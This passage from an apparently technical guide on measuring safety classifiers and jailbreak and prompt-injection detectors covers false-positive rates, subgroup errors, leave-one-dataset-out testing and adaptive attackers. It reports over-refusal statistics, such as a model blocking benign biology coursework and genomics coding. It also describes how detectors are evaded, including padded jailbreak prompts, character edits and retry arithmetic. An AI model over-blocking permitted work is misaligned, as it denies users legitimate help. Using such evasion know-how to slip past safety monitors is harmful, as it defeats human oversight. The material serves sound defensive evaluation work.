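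On Llama-3, MTK caught one of 500 SAA prompts. The equal-spread formula predicts about 63% detection from an AUC of 0.918 at a 5% FPR, or about 55% at the realized FPR of 3.2%. MTK's average over the twelve families on that model was 74.2%, so a paper that reported only the average would not have shown that MTK missed almost every SAA prompt.

SAA scores are close together, so a small change in the threshold can greatly change the detection rate. On Llama-2, detection of SAA rose from 11.4% to 100% as the realized FPR rose from 5.4% to 7.6%, a difference of 11 benign prompts out of 500. Authors should plot each family's detection rate over a range of FPRs around the operating point, because a single figure doesn't show whether a slightly higher FPR would catch the attacks that were missed.

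The published SAA prompts all make the same underlying request, so the team also built a set with 850 different requests. MTK caught 0.7% of these on Llama-3, and 96.9% when the added characters were removed.

Changing MTK's reference bank could improve detection of one attack family and worsen detection of others. On Llama-3, replacing 200 of its malicious reference prompts with SAA-style prompts raised SAA detection from 0.2% to 100% but lowered average detection of the other eleven families from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered SAA detection from 43.8% to 32.4% and average detection of the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. The random seeds in MTK's public release also gave unusually good results, ranking first or second by average AUC among about 50 seeds on every model. A paper about such a detector should report results for several reference banks.

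At a target FPR of 1%, the best detector that reads internal computation was the linear probe on Llama-3, which averaged 41.6% detection across the twelve families. MTK had the highest average AUC on that model, at 0.962, but detected only 17.4% at the same target FPR.

These figures shouldn't be read as a ranking of the detectors, because the team adapted HiddenDetect for the study, ported GradSafe to every model except Llama-2, and reconstructed how MTK's developers chose their threshold, which the public code leaves out. Some families have fewer than 50 prompts but count as much in the averages as those with 500, and a 1% false positive rate on the 500 benign test prompts is five prompts. The models are small and a few years old. The attacks were published jailbreaks that nobody had tuned against these detectors, so a determined attacker would probably do better.

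### Ordinary traffic, hard benign items and subgroups

Estimating how many false alarms an operator will face requires a random sample of the traffic the classifier will see. A detector that guards an email agent should be tested on emails, not chat messages. The sample should keep duplicates, which researchers usually remove, because a single misclassified message can cause many false alarms. For example, PromptGuard's injection score flagged "hello!", which a chat service might receive thousands of times a day but a deduplicated test set would count once.

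Hard benign items, which resemble attacks but are harmless, show whether a classifier reacts to alarming words instead of what the user wants. XSTest (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. NotInject, which Li and Liu published with the InjecGuard detector in 2024, has 339 harmless prompts containing words that are common in injections, such as "ignore". OR-Bench (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) has about 80,000 harmless prompts that language models wrote to sound harmful.

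The rate on a hard set doesn't predict the rate in traffic, since nobody picked the items in proportion to how often users send them. The overall FPR is a weighted average:

overall FPR = (share of hard items × FPR on hard items) + (share of other items × FPR on other items)

Suppose a classifier flags 30% of hard benign items and 0.1% of other benign items. If hard items make up 0.5% of benign traffic, the overall false positive rate is 0.25%, and hard items cause 60% of the false alarms. If they make up 0.05%, the overall rate is about 0.11%. A paper should report the two rates separately so that operators can calculate the overall rate for their own traffic.

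A subgroup is a part of ordinary traffic, such as messages in one language, questions on one topic or requests from one profession. Two classifiers with the same overall false positive rate can have very different rates on a subgroup. Cunningham and colleagues set their linear probe and their separate classifiers to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

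Each subgroup needs its own sample. A sample of 300 benign items with no false positives can show that the overall FPR is below 1%, but if the items are spread over ten languages, it can't show this for any one of them.

### What toxicity classifiers did to identity groups

*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes an early example of subgroup errors in a toxicity classifier, which was trained on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in about 3% of the toxic comments but 0.5% of comments overall, because people often used it as an insult. The classifier learned to treat the word as a sign of toxicity, so it gave high scores to harmless statements in which people used it to describe themselves.

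*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) proposed ways to measure such errors on real comments, which crowd workers labelled for mentions of identity groups. Three of its metrics are AUCs that compare different sets of comments.

| Metric | Toxic comments used | Benign comments used | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|---|
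| Subgroup AUC | Mention the group | Mention the group | The classifier can't tell toxic from benign within the group |
| BPSN AUC | Don't mention the group | Mention the group | Benign mentions of the group score too high, which causes false positives |
| BNSP AUC | Mention the group | Don't mention the group | Toxic comments about the group score too low, which causes misses |

The subgroup AUC can miss a high false positive rate on comments that mention a particular group. Suppose benign comments score 0 on average and toxic ones 3, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that mentioning the group adds 1.5 to any comment's score. The AUC among comments that mention the group is 0.98, the same as among other comments. But a threshold that flags 1% of other benign comments flags 20% of those that mention the group. The BPSN AUC does reflect this problem, falling to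 0.86.

If one benign comment in 100 mentions the group, the overall FPR is only 1.2%, even though the rate is about 20% for comments that mention the group and 1% for the rest. A stricter threshold lowers both rates but increases the relative disparity. When the FPR for other comments is 0.1%, the rate for comments that mention the group is 5.6%, so the ratio between them rises from 20 to 56.

The BPSN AUC still averages over thresholds that no operator would use. Once an operator has chosen a threshold, the most useful figure is each subgroup's FPR at that threshold, along with the number of benign items used to calculate it.

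### Claude Fable 5 and biology

When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That figure combined the classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic also said in the announcement that most requests related to biology and chemistry would fall back to Claude Opus 4.8.

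Both statements can be true. If 3% of sessions concerned biology or chemistry, and all of those and 1% of the rest fell back, the average fallback rate would be just under 4%. Most users would hardly notice the safeguards, but a biology student couldn't use the model for coursework.

Outside tests found a difference in false positives between subjects. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small anonymous test, put 120 questions to Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The questions came from MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exams.

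| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, which suggests that Fable 5's classifiers caused the blocks.

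The test's overall false-positive rate of 36% is not very informative, because it depends on which subjects the tester chose. Without mathematics, philosophy and econometrics, it would have been 57%. The result for high-school biology is much more reliable. Even with only 15 questions, the 95% interval for its false-positive rate is 78% to 100%. The apparent difference in block rates between school biology and virology, with school biology blocked more often, could be due to chance.

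Professional evaluators got equally varied results. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, Fable 5 fell back on about 8% of the tasks in one testing firm's index and refused about 35% of the tasks in a benchmark for agents. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. The anonymous tester had seen no refusals on computer security, so "cybersecurity" evidently covered different kinds of questions. A paper that reports a subgroup's FPR should include examples from that subgroup.

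Vals AI's scores show that an average can hide a large drop in a subgroup. When the firm counted refusals as failures instead of letting Opus 4.8 answer, Fable 5's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

Some of the people affected weren't asking about biology. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking Fable 5 to plan the translation of a genomics program from one programming language to another. The system flagged the request immediately. One case isn't enough to estimate a rate, but it shows that a list of biology topics would miss programmers who write software for biologists.

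For its August 2026 update, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the classifier should block and retrained it. The update cut biology fallbacks by about 85% across the company's products. Anthropic acknowledged that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* (2026) adds that in the weeks before the update, users had complained that harmless requests set off the safeguards, with some sessions stopping partway through a task.

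An update that cuts biology fallbacks by 85% can reduce total fallbacks by very different amounts on different products. If biology caused 80% of fallbacks in a hypothetical chat app and 10% in a hypothetical programming tool, the update would remove 68% of all fallbacks in the app and 8.5% in the tool. A provider should therefore publish the total fallback rate before and after an update for each product.

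The 85% is also an average over subgroups. Anthropic expected the largest improvement on everyday health and educational questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, this time to Claude Opus 5, so professional researchers would have gained much less than students.

Anthropic published no missed-attack rate for biology, either at launch or with the update. For cybersecurity, it reported at launch that Fable 5 had complied with none of an outside partner's harmful single-turn requests. A company can cut flags by 85% by building a better classifier or by raising the threshold, which lets more attacks through. Anthropic says its new classifier is better at distinguishing benign requests from risky ones. To check this, an outsider would need the detection rates of the old and new classifiers on the same attacks.

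Averages over sessions can also hide how interruptions are distributed across users. A 5% rate could mean that every user is interrupted in one session out of 20, or that one user in 20 is interrupted every time. Operators can report the share of users who have more than, say, a fifth of their sessions flagged.

### What a production flag rate measures

The best-known production figures for safety classifiers are 0.38% and 0.05%, both for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. Neither is a false positive rate, and they measure different things.

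In February 2025, Anthropic compared Claude's refusals with and without the classifiers on a random sample of 5,000 conversations. The refusal rate was 0.38% higher with the classifiers (about 19 conversations, if that means percentage points), but the difference was not statistically significant. This net increase excludes any conversations the classifiers flagged that Claude would have refused anyway.

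The later system's 0.05% is the share of queries, not conversations, that it flagged, so it includes correct refusals. Cunningham and colleagues describe this rate as substantially lower than 0.38%, which suggests a nearly eightfold improvement, but their own comparison of four systems on production traffic shows a smaller one.

| System | Share of production queries refused |
|---|---|
| Previous generation | 0.073% |
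| Single exchange classifier | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 0.036% |
| Final production system | 0.050% |

On this measure, the final system refuses about a third fewer queries than the previous generation, but it refuses more than either of the systems in between. Its main advantages were that it used less compute and that testers found fewer serious vulnerabilities in it.

An operator can turn a flag rate into an FPR by reading a random sample of the flags:

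FPR = flag rate × share of flags that are wrong / share of traffic that is benign

When attacks are rare, the last term is close to 1. For example, if 60% of the final system's refusals were mistakes, its FPR would be about 0.03%. Cunningham and colleagues don't report what percentage of refusals were mistakes.

### When "benign" items are really attacks

Measuring an FPR requires deciding which items are benign. Some researchers assume that all ordinary traffic is benign, and others rely on automatic labels, as the Albany team did for WildChat.

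An automatic labeller can bias the FPR in either direction. Attacks that it misses stay in the benign set, where correctly flagging them counts as a false positive and raises the FPR. Harmless prompts that it wrongly marks as harmful are removed from the set, and a new detector would often get these wrong too. The remaining prompts may then be easier than real traffic, which would make the FPR too low.

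Hidden attacks also limit the detection rate that a paper can measure. Let ε be the share of a supposedly benign set that consists of attacks. The share of the set that the classifier flags is then

(1 − ε) × true FPR + ε × detection rate

If the author sets the threshold to flag a share α of the set, the second term can't exceed α, so the detection rate on the hidden attacks is at most α / ε. If the target is 0.1% and hidden attacks make up 0.2% of the set, even a perfect classifier could catch only half of them. If the hidden attacks resemble those in the test set, its measured detection rate will also be about 50%. With 0.5% hidden attacks, the rate at which Shire and Kim's two reviewers disagreed, the limit is 20%.

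Reading the items flagged at the lowest threshold the paper reports is enough to correct the FPR. An unflagged attack hardly affects the FPR, since it only makes the denominator slightly too large.

Suppose a detector flags 150 of 100,000 supposedly benign exchanges, for an apparent FPR of 0.15%. Reviewers read all 150 and find 60 attacks, 80 harmless exchanges and 10 that they can't decide on. The FPR is then between 0.08% and 0.09%, depending on how the author counts the unclear cases. Reviewers who know that the detector flagged every exchange they read may lean towards agreeing with it, so mixing in some unflagged exchanges without saying which they are is sensible.

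Reviewers also need a written definition of an attack, because a stricter definition can change the results a lot. The Albany team read 40 replies that a standard benchmark's grader had marked as harmful, and only three met the team's stricter test, which was that an attacker could act on the reply.

To read flagged production traffic, an operator has to keep it, which reduces users' privacy. With Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring that all traffic be kept for 30 days, partly to identify and reduce false positives. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a set of reasoning tests, then declined to run its verified evaluations because it didn't want to expose its private questions. An operator that can't keep traffic could let users contest a flag and submit the exchange for review. The contested flags would reveal kinds of mistakes the operator hadn't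 thought to test for, but they couldn't be used to estimate the FPR, because the users who complain are not a random sample.

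## How to test on attacks the classifier was not trained on

Developers often pool several public datasets, shuffle the items, set some aside for testing and train the detector on the rest. Every test item then comes from a source the detector was trained on, whereas real attackers may use methods that appear in none of the datasets.

### What a random split gives away

Suppose all the benign examples in a pool are office emails and all the attacks are jailbreaks. A detector could score perfectly on a random train-test split just by learning to recognize emails. Once deployed, it would miss an injection hidden in an email and might flag a harmless role-playing prompt.

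Max Fomin's pool for *When Benchmarks Lie* has the same weakness on a larger scale. It holds 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 public datasets. Fomin merged two datasets that share a system prompt, which left 17 for testing. Six of these are entirely malicious, five are entirely benign and six are mixed.

Consider a rule that ignores an item's content and scores it by the share of attacks in its source dataset. Based on the published sizes and labels, this rule would have an AUC of about 0.97 on this pool. Giving every item the majority label of its dataset would be right 90% of the time.

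A detector can often identify which dataset a prompt came from without being given the dataset's name. Fomin trained a separate classifier to identify each prompt's source from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. It was right 89.1% of the time, compared with 5.6% for random guessing among the 18 datasets. Its accuracy rose to 96.6% with features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into a much larger set of signals, few of which are active at once.

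### Leaving one dataset out

Fomin's fix for the evaluation is to train on all the datasets but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until each dataset has been left out once. Researchers who study how models perform on new kinds of data have long used this design, but it was not standard for testing detectors of malicious prompts.

He trained linear probes on four models and compared the results with those from ordinary cross-validation, which randomly divides the items into five parts and tests on each part once.

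| Model | AUC, random split | AUC, dataset left out | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

On the random split, the four probes look equally good and nearly perfect. With whole datasets left out, every one does worse than the rule that only looks up the source would on the pool. Using a much larger model didn't help, and a probe on Llama-3.3-70B had an AUC of 0.910. The figures may be slightly too high, because Fomin chose which layer of a model to read partly by its results on the left-out datasets.

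The pooled figure combines widely varying results. The next table shows what the Llama-3.1-8B probe flagged at a threshold of 0.5 in each dataset that contains only one kind of item.

| Dataset left out | Contents | Items | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent | Injections in tool results | 1,054 | 98.9% |
| AdvBench | Harmful requests | 520 | 90.8% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 10,114 | 79.4% |
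| LLMail | Injections in emails | 9,998 | 71.4% |
| Yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | 1,034 | 55.8% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests | 400 | 42.8% |
| Enron | Benign emails | 10,000 | 17.4% |
| 10k Prompts | Benign prompts | 9,924 | 7.6% |
| SoftAge | Benign prompts | 1,001 | 4.9% |
| OpenOrca | Benign instructions | 9,997 | 2.0% |
| Dolly | Benign instructions | 10,000 | 0.4% |

The false-positive rate on an unfamiliar benign source could be 0.4% or 17.4%, and an operator could not have predicted which from the random split. Results on the same dataset also varied between models. The Llama probe caught nearly every InjecAgent attack, but the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none.

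Fomin also compared the Llama probe with production classifiers at equal false-positive rates. At 3%, the probe caught 60.4% of indirect injections (those hidden in material the model reads), against 27.4% for Meta's Llama Guard. He writes in his introduction that probes also outperform Prompt Guard 2 on such injections, but in his detailed results, at Prompt Guard 2's false-positive rate of 0.4%, the probe caught 20.5% and Prompt Guard 2 caught 37.3%. Prompt Guard 2 also caught more than twice as many jailbreaks as the probe. Papers that test on left-out datasets still need to measure detection at a low false-positive rate.

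### What the gap can and cannot tell you

Leaving a dataset out of training changes several things at once, as Mosscap shows. Each Mosscap prompt starts with the same system prompt, which contains a password and an instruction never to reveal it. No other dataset in the merged pool uses that text, and none is devoted to extracting passwords. When Fomin left Mosscap out, the probe was therefore tested on a new format, topic and type of attack together. Its accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 99.5% on Mosscap's official test set when the training data included Mosscap. Readers can't tell from those two numbers how much of the drop came from each change.

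Even a perfect score on Mosscap would be hard to interpret. Prompt Guard 2 and two other off-the-shelf detectors each flagged 100% of the dataset, but they may have been responding either to the attacks or to the system prompt, which mentions passwords and ignoring instructions. A few hundred harmless questions under the same system prompt would show which, but the dataset doesn't include any.

Fomin tried to isolate the effect of attack type by leaving out whole categories. Detection of harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6% when neither AdvBench nor HarmBench was in the training data. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, leaving out the whole category lowered accuracy by only about a point more than leaving out one dataset, so training on other datasets in the same category had evidently helped the probe little. Results on LLMail improved by 9.9 points when the other injection datasets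 were also left out.

The gap also appears on datasets that contain both attacks and benign examples, so single-class datasets are not its only cause. Fomin found an average gap of 12.5 points across five such datasets, where knowing the source doesn't settle the label. He excluded a sixth, BIPIA, because 95% of it is malicious. On Jayavibhav, which is half attacks and half benign, accuracy was 94.5% on the official test set and 69.1% when the dataset was left out of training. A detector can presumably learn patterns in how one dataset's attacks were written, or in how its labellers defined an attack, and those patterns don't help on other datasets.

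Part of the fall in AUC may also come from pooling the results. The 0.912 pools scores from 17 separately trained probes, and the best threshold for a dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. If one probe gives higher scores overall than another, the pooled ranking gets worse even when each probe ranks its own dataset well. An operator who has to use one threshold for all traffic would still be affected by that shift, but the fix is different from the fix for a probe that can't recognise the attacks.

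Fomin tested seven ways to close the gap. The table shows how each changed overall performance on left-out datasets.

| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Train the detector so that its features don't reveal the source dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the source | −1.75 |
| Give items from small datasets much more weight | −1.0 |
| Give items from small datasets somewhat more weight | −0.5 |
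| Balance the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance attacks and benign items | −0.1 to 0 |
| Delete 22 features that depend on particular datasets (Gemma only) | +0.7 |

The second remedy, removing the directions that identify the dataset, caused a small average loss. Removing 16 random directions made almost no difference, so the directions that identify the dataset must also carry some information about attacks. The effect varied widely between datasets, with a gain of 21.4 points on LLMail and a loss of 34.4 on InjecAgent.

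These results don't prove that the probes fail because they recognise datasets. Fomin found 14 features in the Llama probe whose weight fell by at least half when he left out one of the datasets, but deleting them changed the average AUC by only 0.1 points, so he doesn't claim that such features cause the gap. He also tuned the seven remedies only moderately, so a better version of one of them might work. For judging a paper, the measurement matters more than the explanation, because an AUC of 0.996 from a random split poorly predicted performance on any new source, whatever the cause.

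### The precedent in hate-speech detection

Hate-speech researchers ran into the same problem years earlier. *All You Need Is “Love”* reproduced seven models and found that they did well only on the type of data they were trained on. It concluded that the data and labelling criteria matter more than the model's architecture.

In *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019) looked for the causes. They reproduced the two best published results on a popular collection of about 16,000 tweets, each from a different model, then removed the flaws one at a time. The table shows the macro-F1 at each stage.

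| Test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.931 | 0.945 |
| Without the leak between training and test data | 0.731 | 0.796 |
| No author in both training and test data | 0.439 | 0.349 |
| Trained on the whole collection, tested on a different one | 0.475 | 0.472 |

The first two rows use three classes (sexist, racist and neither) and the last two use only hateful and not hateful, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. But the drop is large enough that there is little doubt about the direction of the effect.

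Test data leaked into the training of both models. Model A's developers computed its word features from the whole labelled collection, including the test items. Model B's developers included every hateful tweet three times to balance the classes before splitting the data. Arango and colleagues estimate that a program could catch 38% of the hateful test tweets by looking for copies in the training data. This estimate is too low, because 38% is the chance that any given hateful tweet has copies in both the training and test sets. A hateful tweet in the test set has two other copies, and with 85% of the data used for training, the chance that at least one of them is in the training set is about 98%. Looking for copies alone would therefore have given an F1 of about 0.99.

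A less obvious problem was that two users had written 65% of the hateful tweets in the collection. Arango and colleagues calculate that a rule that only recognised those two users would have an F1 of 87%. When they put all of each user's tweets on the same side of the train/test split, Model A detected 15% of hateful tweets and Model B 3.5%. This test is severe, because when so few users wrote the hateful tweets, a model has little to learn from except those users' habits. The results show that the collection couldn't support the published claim, but they don't show that the architectures were worthless.

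They then tried to fix this by limiting each user to 250 tweets per class and adding hateful tweets from another collection, and tested again on the different dataset. F1 for hateful tweets rose from 0.21 to 0.53 for Model A and from 0.22 to 0.62 for Model B, with half as much training data. But the error rates were less encouraging.

| Model | Detection before | False positives before | Detection after | False positives after |
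|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.5% | 4.1% | 64.4% | 57.6% |
| B | 13.2% | 6.5% | 87.3% | 67.5% |

Both models now flagged most of the harmless tweets. The effect size d, calculated with the formula given earlier, fell from about 0.6 to 0.2 for Model A and rose from about 0.4 to 0.7 for Model B. So the repair probably made Model B better at telling the classes apart, but mostly made Model A flag more tweets of both classes.

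Naturally occurring duplicates may distort results much less than copies made before the split. *Enhancing Data Quality through Simple De-duplication* (2024) compared models on offensive-language datasets with and without duplicates. On OLID, a set of tweets, the best macro-F1 was 75.3 with duplicates and 75.8 without. Removing duplicates changed which version of the model ranked first, but the top five scores were so close that the change in order could be noise. Removing duplicates takes little effort and is worth doing, but it does not replace testing on data from a new source.

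### Moderation tools on chatbot prompts

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, tested toxicity detectors built largely for social media on messages to a chatbot. They collected 10,166 prompts that users had typed into a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna and labelled 7.1% of them, including some jailbreaks, as toxic.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Recall on jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
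| OpenAI's moderation tool | 84.3% | 11.7% | 10.5% |
| Perspective API | 90.9% | 2.7% | 1.2% |
| HateBERT | 6.3% | 77.3% | 60.5% |
| ToxDectRoberta | 75.9% | 22.4% | 8.1% |
| RoBERTa trained on six older datasets | 50.2% | 37.2% | 5.1% |
| RoBERTa trained on ToxicChat | 75.9% | 68.7% | 83.5% |

The last two rows are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in training data. Training on the right kind of conversation nearly doubled recall and raised precision.

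Lin and colleagues ran the two commercial tools at their standard thresholds, which may have made the tools look worse than they were. Perspective's recommended threshold was 0.7. In a trial, the team found that a threshold of about 0.04 would have missed only 1 of 48 toxic prompts, and they used it to choose which prompts to label by hand. It would also have flagged roughly a third of the benign prompts, which is too many for an operator. But Perspective could rank chatbot prompts to some extent, and its recall was only 2.7% largely because the threshold was chosen for other text. A paper that tests on a new source should report both the result at the old threshold and the ROC curve, so that readers can tell a bad threshold from a bad ranking.

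The 68.7% in the last row comes from a random split of one dataset, so it has the weakness described at the start of this section. It is a reasonable forecast for more prompts from the same demo. It may be too high for another chatbot, especially on jailbreaks, because users tend to copy jailbreak templates from one another and some templates may appear in both halves of the split.

*HateDay* (2024) goes further and tests public hate-speech models on a sample built to represent one day of Twitter across languages and countries. Leaving out one benchmark at a time tests a detector on other researchers' datasets, which may also differ from deployment traffic. A representative sample avoids this problem, but researchers must label many harmless messages to find a few hateful ones.

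### How to split the data and report the results

These cases suggest the following procedure.

1. Before splitting, group the items that share an origin. A group might be near-identical texts, rewrites of one request, attacks built on one template, or messages from one author. Drop the redundant copies or keep each group on one side of the split.
2. Leave out each dataset in turn. Then leave out each attack family in turn, removing it from every dataset in which it occurs.
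3. Set the threshold on benign items from the training sources and freeze it before looking at the dataset left out.
4. Choose layers, features and settings without using the left-out results. If that isn't possible, keep one dataset aside that plays no part until the end.
5. Report the detection rate for every family and the false-positive rate for every benign source, with the number of items in each. Put the worst family next to the mean.

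Researchers need to search for duplicates across datasets as well as within them. Fomin found that 10.5% of his items, all of them benign, were exact copies of items in another dataset. Leaving out a dataset doesn't remove copies of its prompts from the others, so his false-positive rates on unseen benign sources may be somewhat too low. Repeated messages in a random sample of real traffic should stay in the test set, but the detector shouldn't have trained on them.

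It also helps to check the pool by training a classifier to predict each example's source dataset and computing the AUC of a rule that scores examples by source alone. If that rule's AUC is 0.97, a detector's AUC of 0.99 on a random split is little evidence that it can recognize attacks. The best fix is to collect both classes in every format, for instance by pairing each email that contains an injection with a similar email that doesn't.

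Someone testing a finished product can't exclude attacks from its training data and often doesn't know what that data contains. It is therefore safest to test on attacks published after the product's release, although these may still be variations on older ones.

The mean detection rate over attack families depends on which families the author chose. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks in each of three families and 10% in a fourth, for a mean of 74%. Adding three more easy families raises the mean to 83% without any change to the detector. The rate on the worst family stays at 10%, and an attacker with a choice of methods would eventually find that family. In the University at Albany team's jailbreak results, for example, the average was respectable even though the detector almost never caught attacks from one family.

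A family can also be too broad to summarize with one detection rate. AdvBench and HarmBench both count as harmful requests in Fomin's pool, but the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench. Combining them would give a rate of about 70%, well below the AdvBench rate and well above the HarmBench rate.

Reporting the number of attacks tested matters most for the family with the worst result, because the lowest of many noisy rates tends to understate the true rate. If a detector truly caught 80% of attacks in each of twelve families, and the author tested 50 from each, the lowest measured rate would be about 71% on average. With 500 from each, it would be about 77%. If the detector caught 5 of 20 attacks from one family, the 95% interval for that family's detection rate would be 9% to 49%. The paper should include that result in its table, but more attacks from the family should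 be tested before anyone bases an argument on it.

### When another classifier supplies the answers

These methods all test attacks that somebody has already collected. The attacks in real traffic are never fully known, because finding them all would mean reading every exchange. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes about 133 million exchanges that Anthropic's classifiers for biological and chemical weapons had not screened. One person reading an exchange a minute would need more than a thousand working years to read them all. Random sampling is little better when attacks are rare. If one exchange in 10,000 is an attack, a reviewer would have to read about a million to find 100 attacks.

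Companies therefore often use a stronger classifier as the reference. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Anthropic in which a hidden instruction prompts Claude, right after each reply, to assess whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved and how urgently a person should review it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. On Claude Fable 5, at a 1% false-positive rate, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of those that the stronger classifier rated high-priority.

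Zhang and colleagues state this carefully, but the qualification is easily dropped when others repeat it. 凤凰网's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that the system caught 78% of potentially violating conversations. That would be a detection rate for misuse, which nobody measured.

The gap between the two depends on what the stronger classifier misses. Let R be the share of all harmful conversations that it flags, and assume for simplicity that all its flags are correct. Self-assessment then catches at least 0.78 × R of the harmful conversations, and at most 0.78 × R + (1 − R) if it also catches everything the stronger classifier missed. The true detection rate is therefore between 70% and 80% for R = 90%, and between 39% and 89% for R = 50%.

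The relative figure equals the true detection rate if self-assessment is as good at catching the conversations the stronger classifier misses as the ones it flags. That is unlikely when both are language models applying similar rules, because a well-disguised request will tend to fool both. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic also trained Claude's assessments on examples written by a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. If the stronger classifier shares that model's blind spots, Claude would have learned them in training, and the 78% would overestimate the true detection rate.

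Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. Under a score based on agreement with the reference, such finds earn no credit and may count as false positives. This would barely change the false-positive rate, since real misuse missed by the reference can only be a small share of traffic, but it could make precision look much worse than it is.

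An operator who trusts the stronger classifier but can't run it on every conversation can use the 78% and 94% to estimate how much of its output a low-compute check would preserve. The figures can also support comparisons between low-compute checks, provided that none of them learned from the reference. 凤凰网 reports that recall at a 1% false-positive rate rose from about 16% on the smallest of four models to 96% on the largest, which is good evidence that the method works better with larger models.

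For a test in the same report, Anthropic removed all examples of cyberattacks or of financial fraud from the training data for self-assessment, and recall on those categories hardly fell. This is encouraging, and a much better result than Fomin's probes had on harmful requests. But Claude's earlier training presumably included a lot of text about hacking and fraud, so the test shows that Claude can apply general knowledge to a category without labelled examples. It is weaker evidence of how well Claude would detect a kind of misuse that nobody has written about yet.

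An operator can estimate the true detection rate more accurately by having people read some of the traffic. Reviewers could read a sample of the conversations on which the two classifiers disagree, to see how many of the reference classifier's flags are wrong and how many attacks it misses that the other classifier catches. They could also read a random sample of the conversations that neither flagged, sampling more heavily from those that scored just below a threshold. Reading even a few hundred of these would reveal the kinds of attack that both classifiers miss if they are common in the traffic, but not if they are rare.

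Counting conversations can mislead here, as counting tweets misled the hate-speech researchers. 凤凰网 reports that a self-assessment traced more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse to a single customer. If one account supplies most of the harmful conversations in a test, the detection rate mostly measures how well the classifier recognises that account's requests. Reporting the share of offending accounts with at least one flag, alongside the share of harmful conversations flagged, would show whether the result holds for more than one account.

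## How to test against attackers who adapt to the classifier

Testing a classifier on attack families left out of its training shows how it handles unfamiliar attacks, but those attacks were written without access to the classifier. A real attacker can revise attempts that fail, which this test doesn't measure.

A static evaluation runs a classifier on a fixed set of attacks that researchers collected without reference to that classifier. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the specific defence being tested. Papers usually report adaptive tests as an attack success rate, which is either the share of attempts that get past the defence and achieve the attacker's aim, or the share of attack goals achieved this way.

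### Why a fixed set overstates robustness

The detection rate on a fixed set of past attacks is an average, but a claim of robustness is about the best attack that someone will find. If a classifier catches every attack from nine of ten equally common methods and 40% from the tenth, its detection rate is 94%. Once attackers all switch to the tenth method, the detection rate in deployment will fall to 40%.

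Attackers can also retry. If each try independently gets through with probability p, at least one of n tries gets through with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Detection rate per try | At least one success in 10 tries | In 100 tries | In 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 99% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

An attacker's attempts aren't independent in practice. Most classifiers give the same prompt the same score every time, so repeating a prompt works less well than the table suggests, while an attacker who learns from each failure may do better.

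Each failed try also produces a flag. At 99% detection, an attacker gets flagged 99 times on average before the first success. If the operator closes an account after ten flags, the attacker has about a 10% chance of success with each account. The same classifier therefore protects much better when flags count against an account than when they only lead to a refusal.

In 2018, Gröndahl and colleagues objected that earlier work on hate-speech detection had considered only "naive adversaries" who don't try to evade it. In *All You Need Is "Love"*, they applied six simple automatic changes to hateful text, all meant to leave it readable to a person, and ran the results through the seven detectors they had reproduced. Every detector was vulnerable. Combining two changes completely broke the detectors that read whole words and badly weakened those that read individual characters, as well as Google's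 Perspective. Training on altered text helped but didn't fully solve the problem.

On ordinary test data, the character-based and word-based designs had performed about equally well when trained on the same dataset, so nothing in those results suggested that one kind would hold up better under attack.

### Twelve defences under deliberate attack

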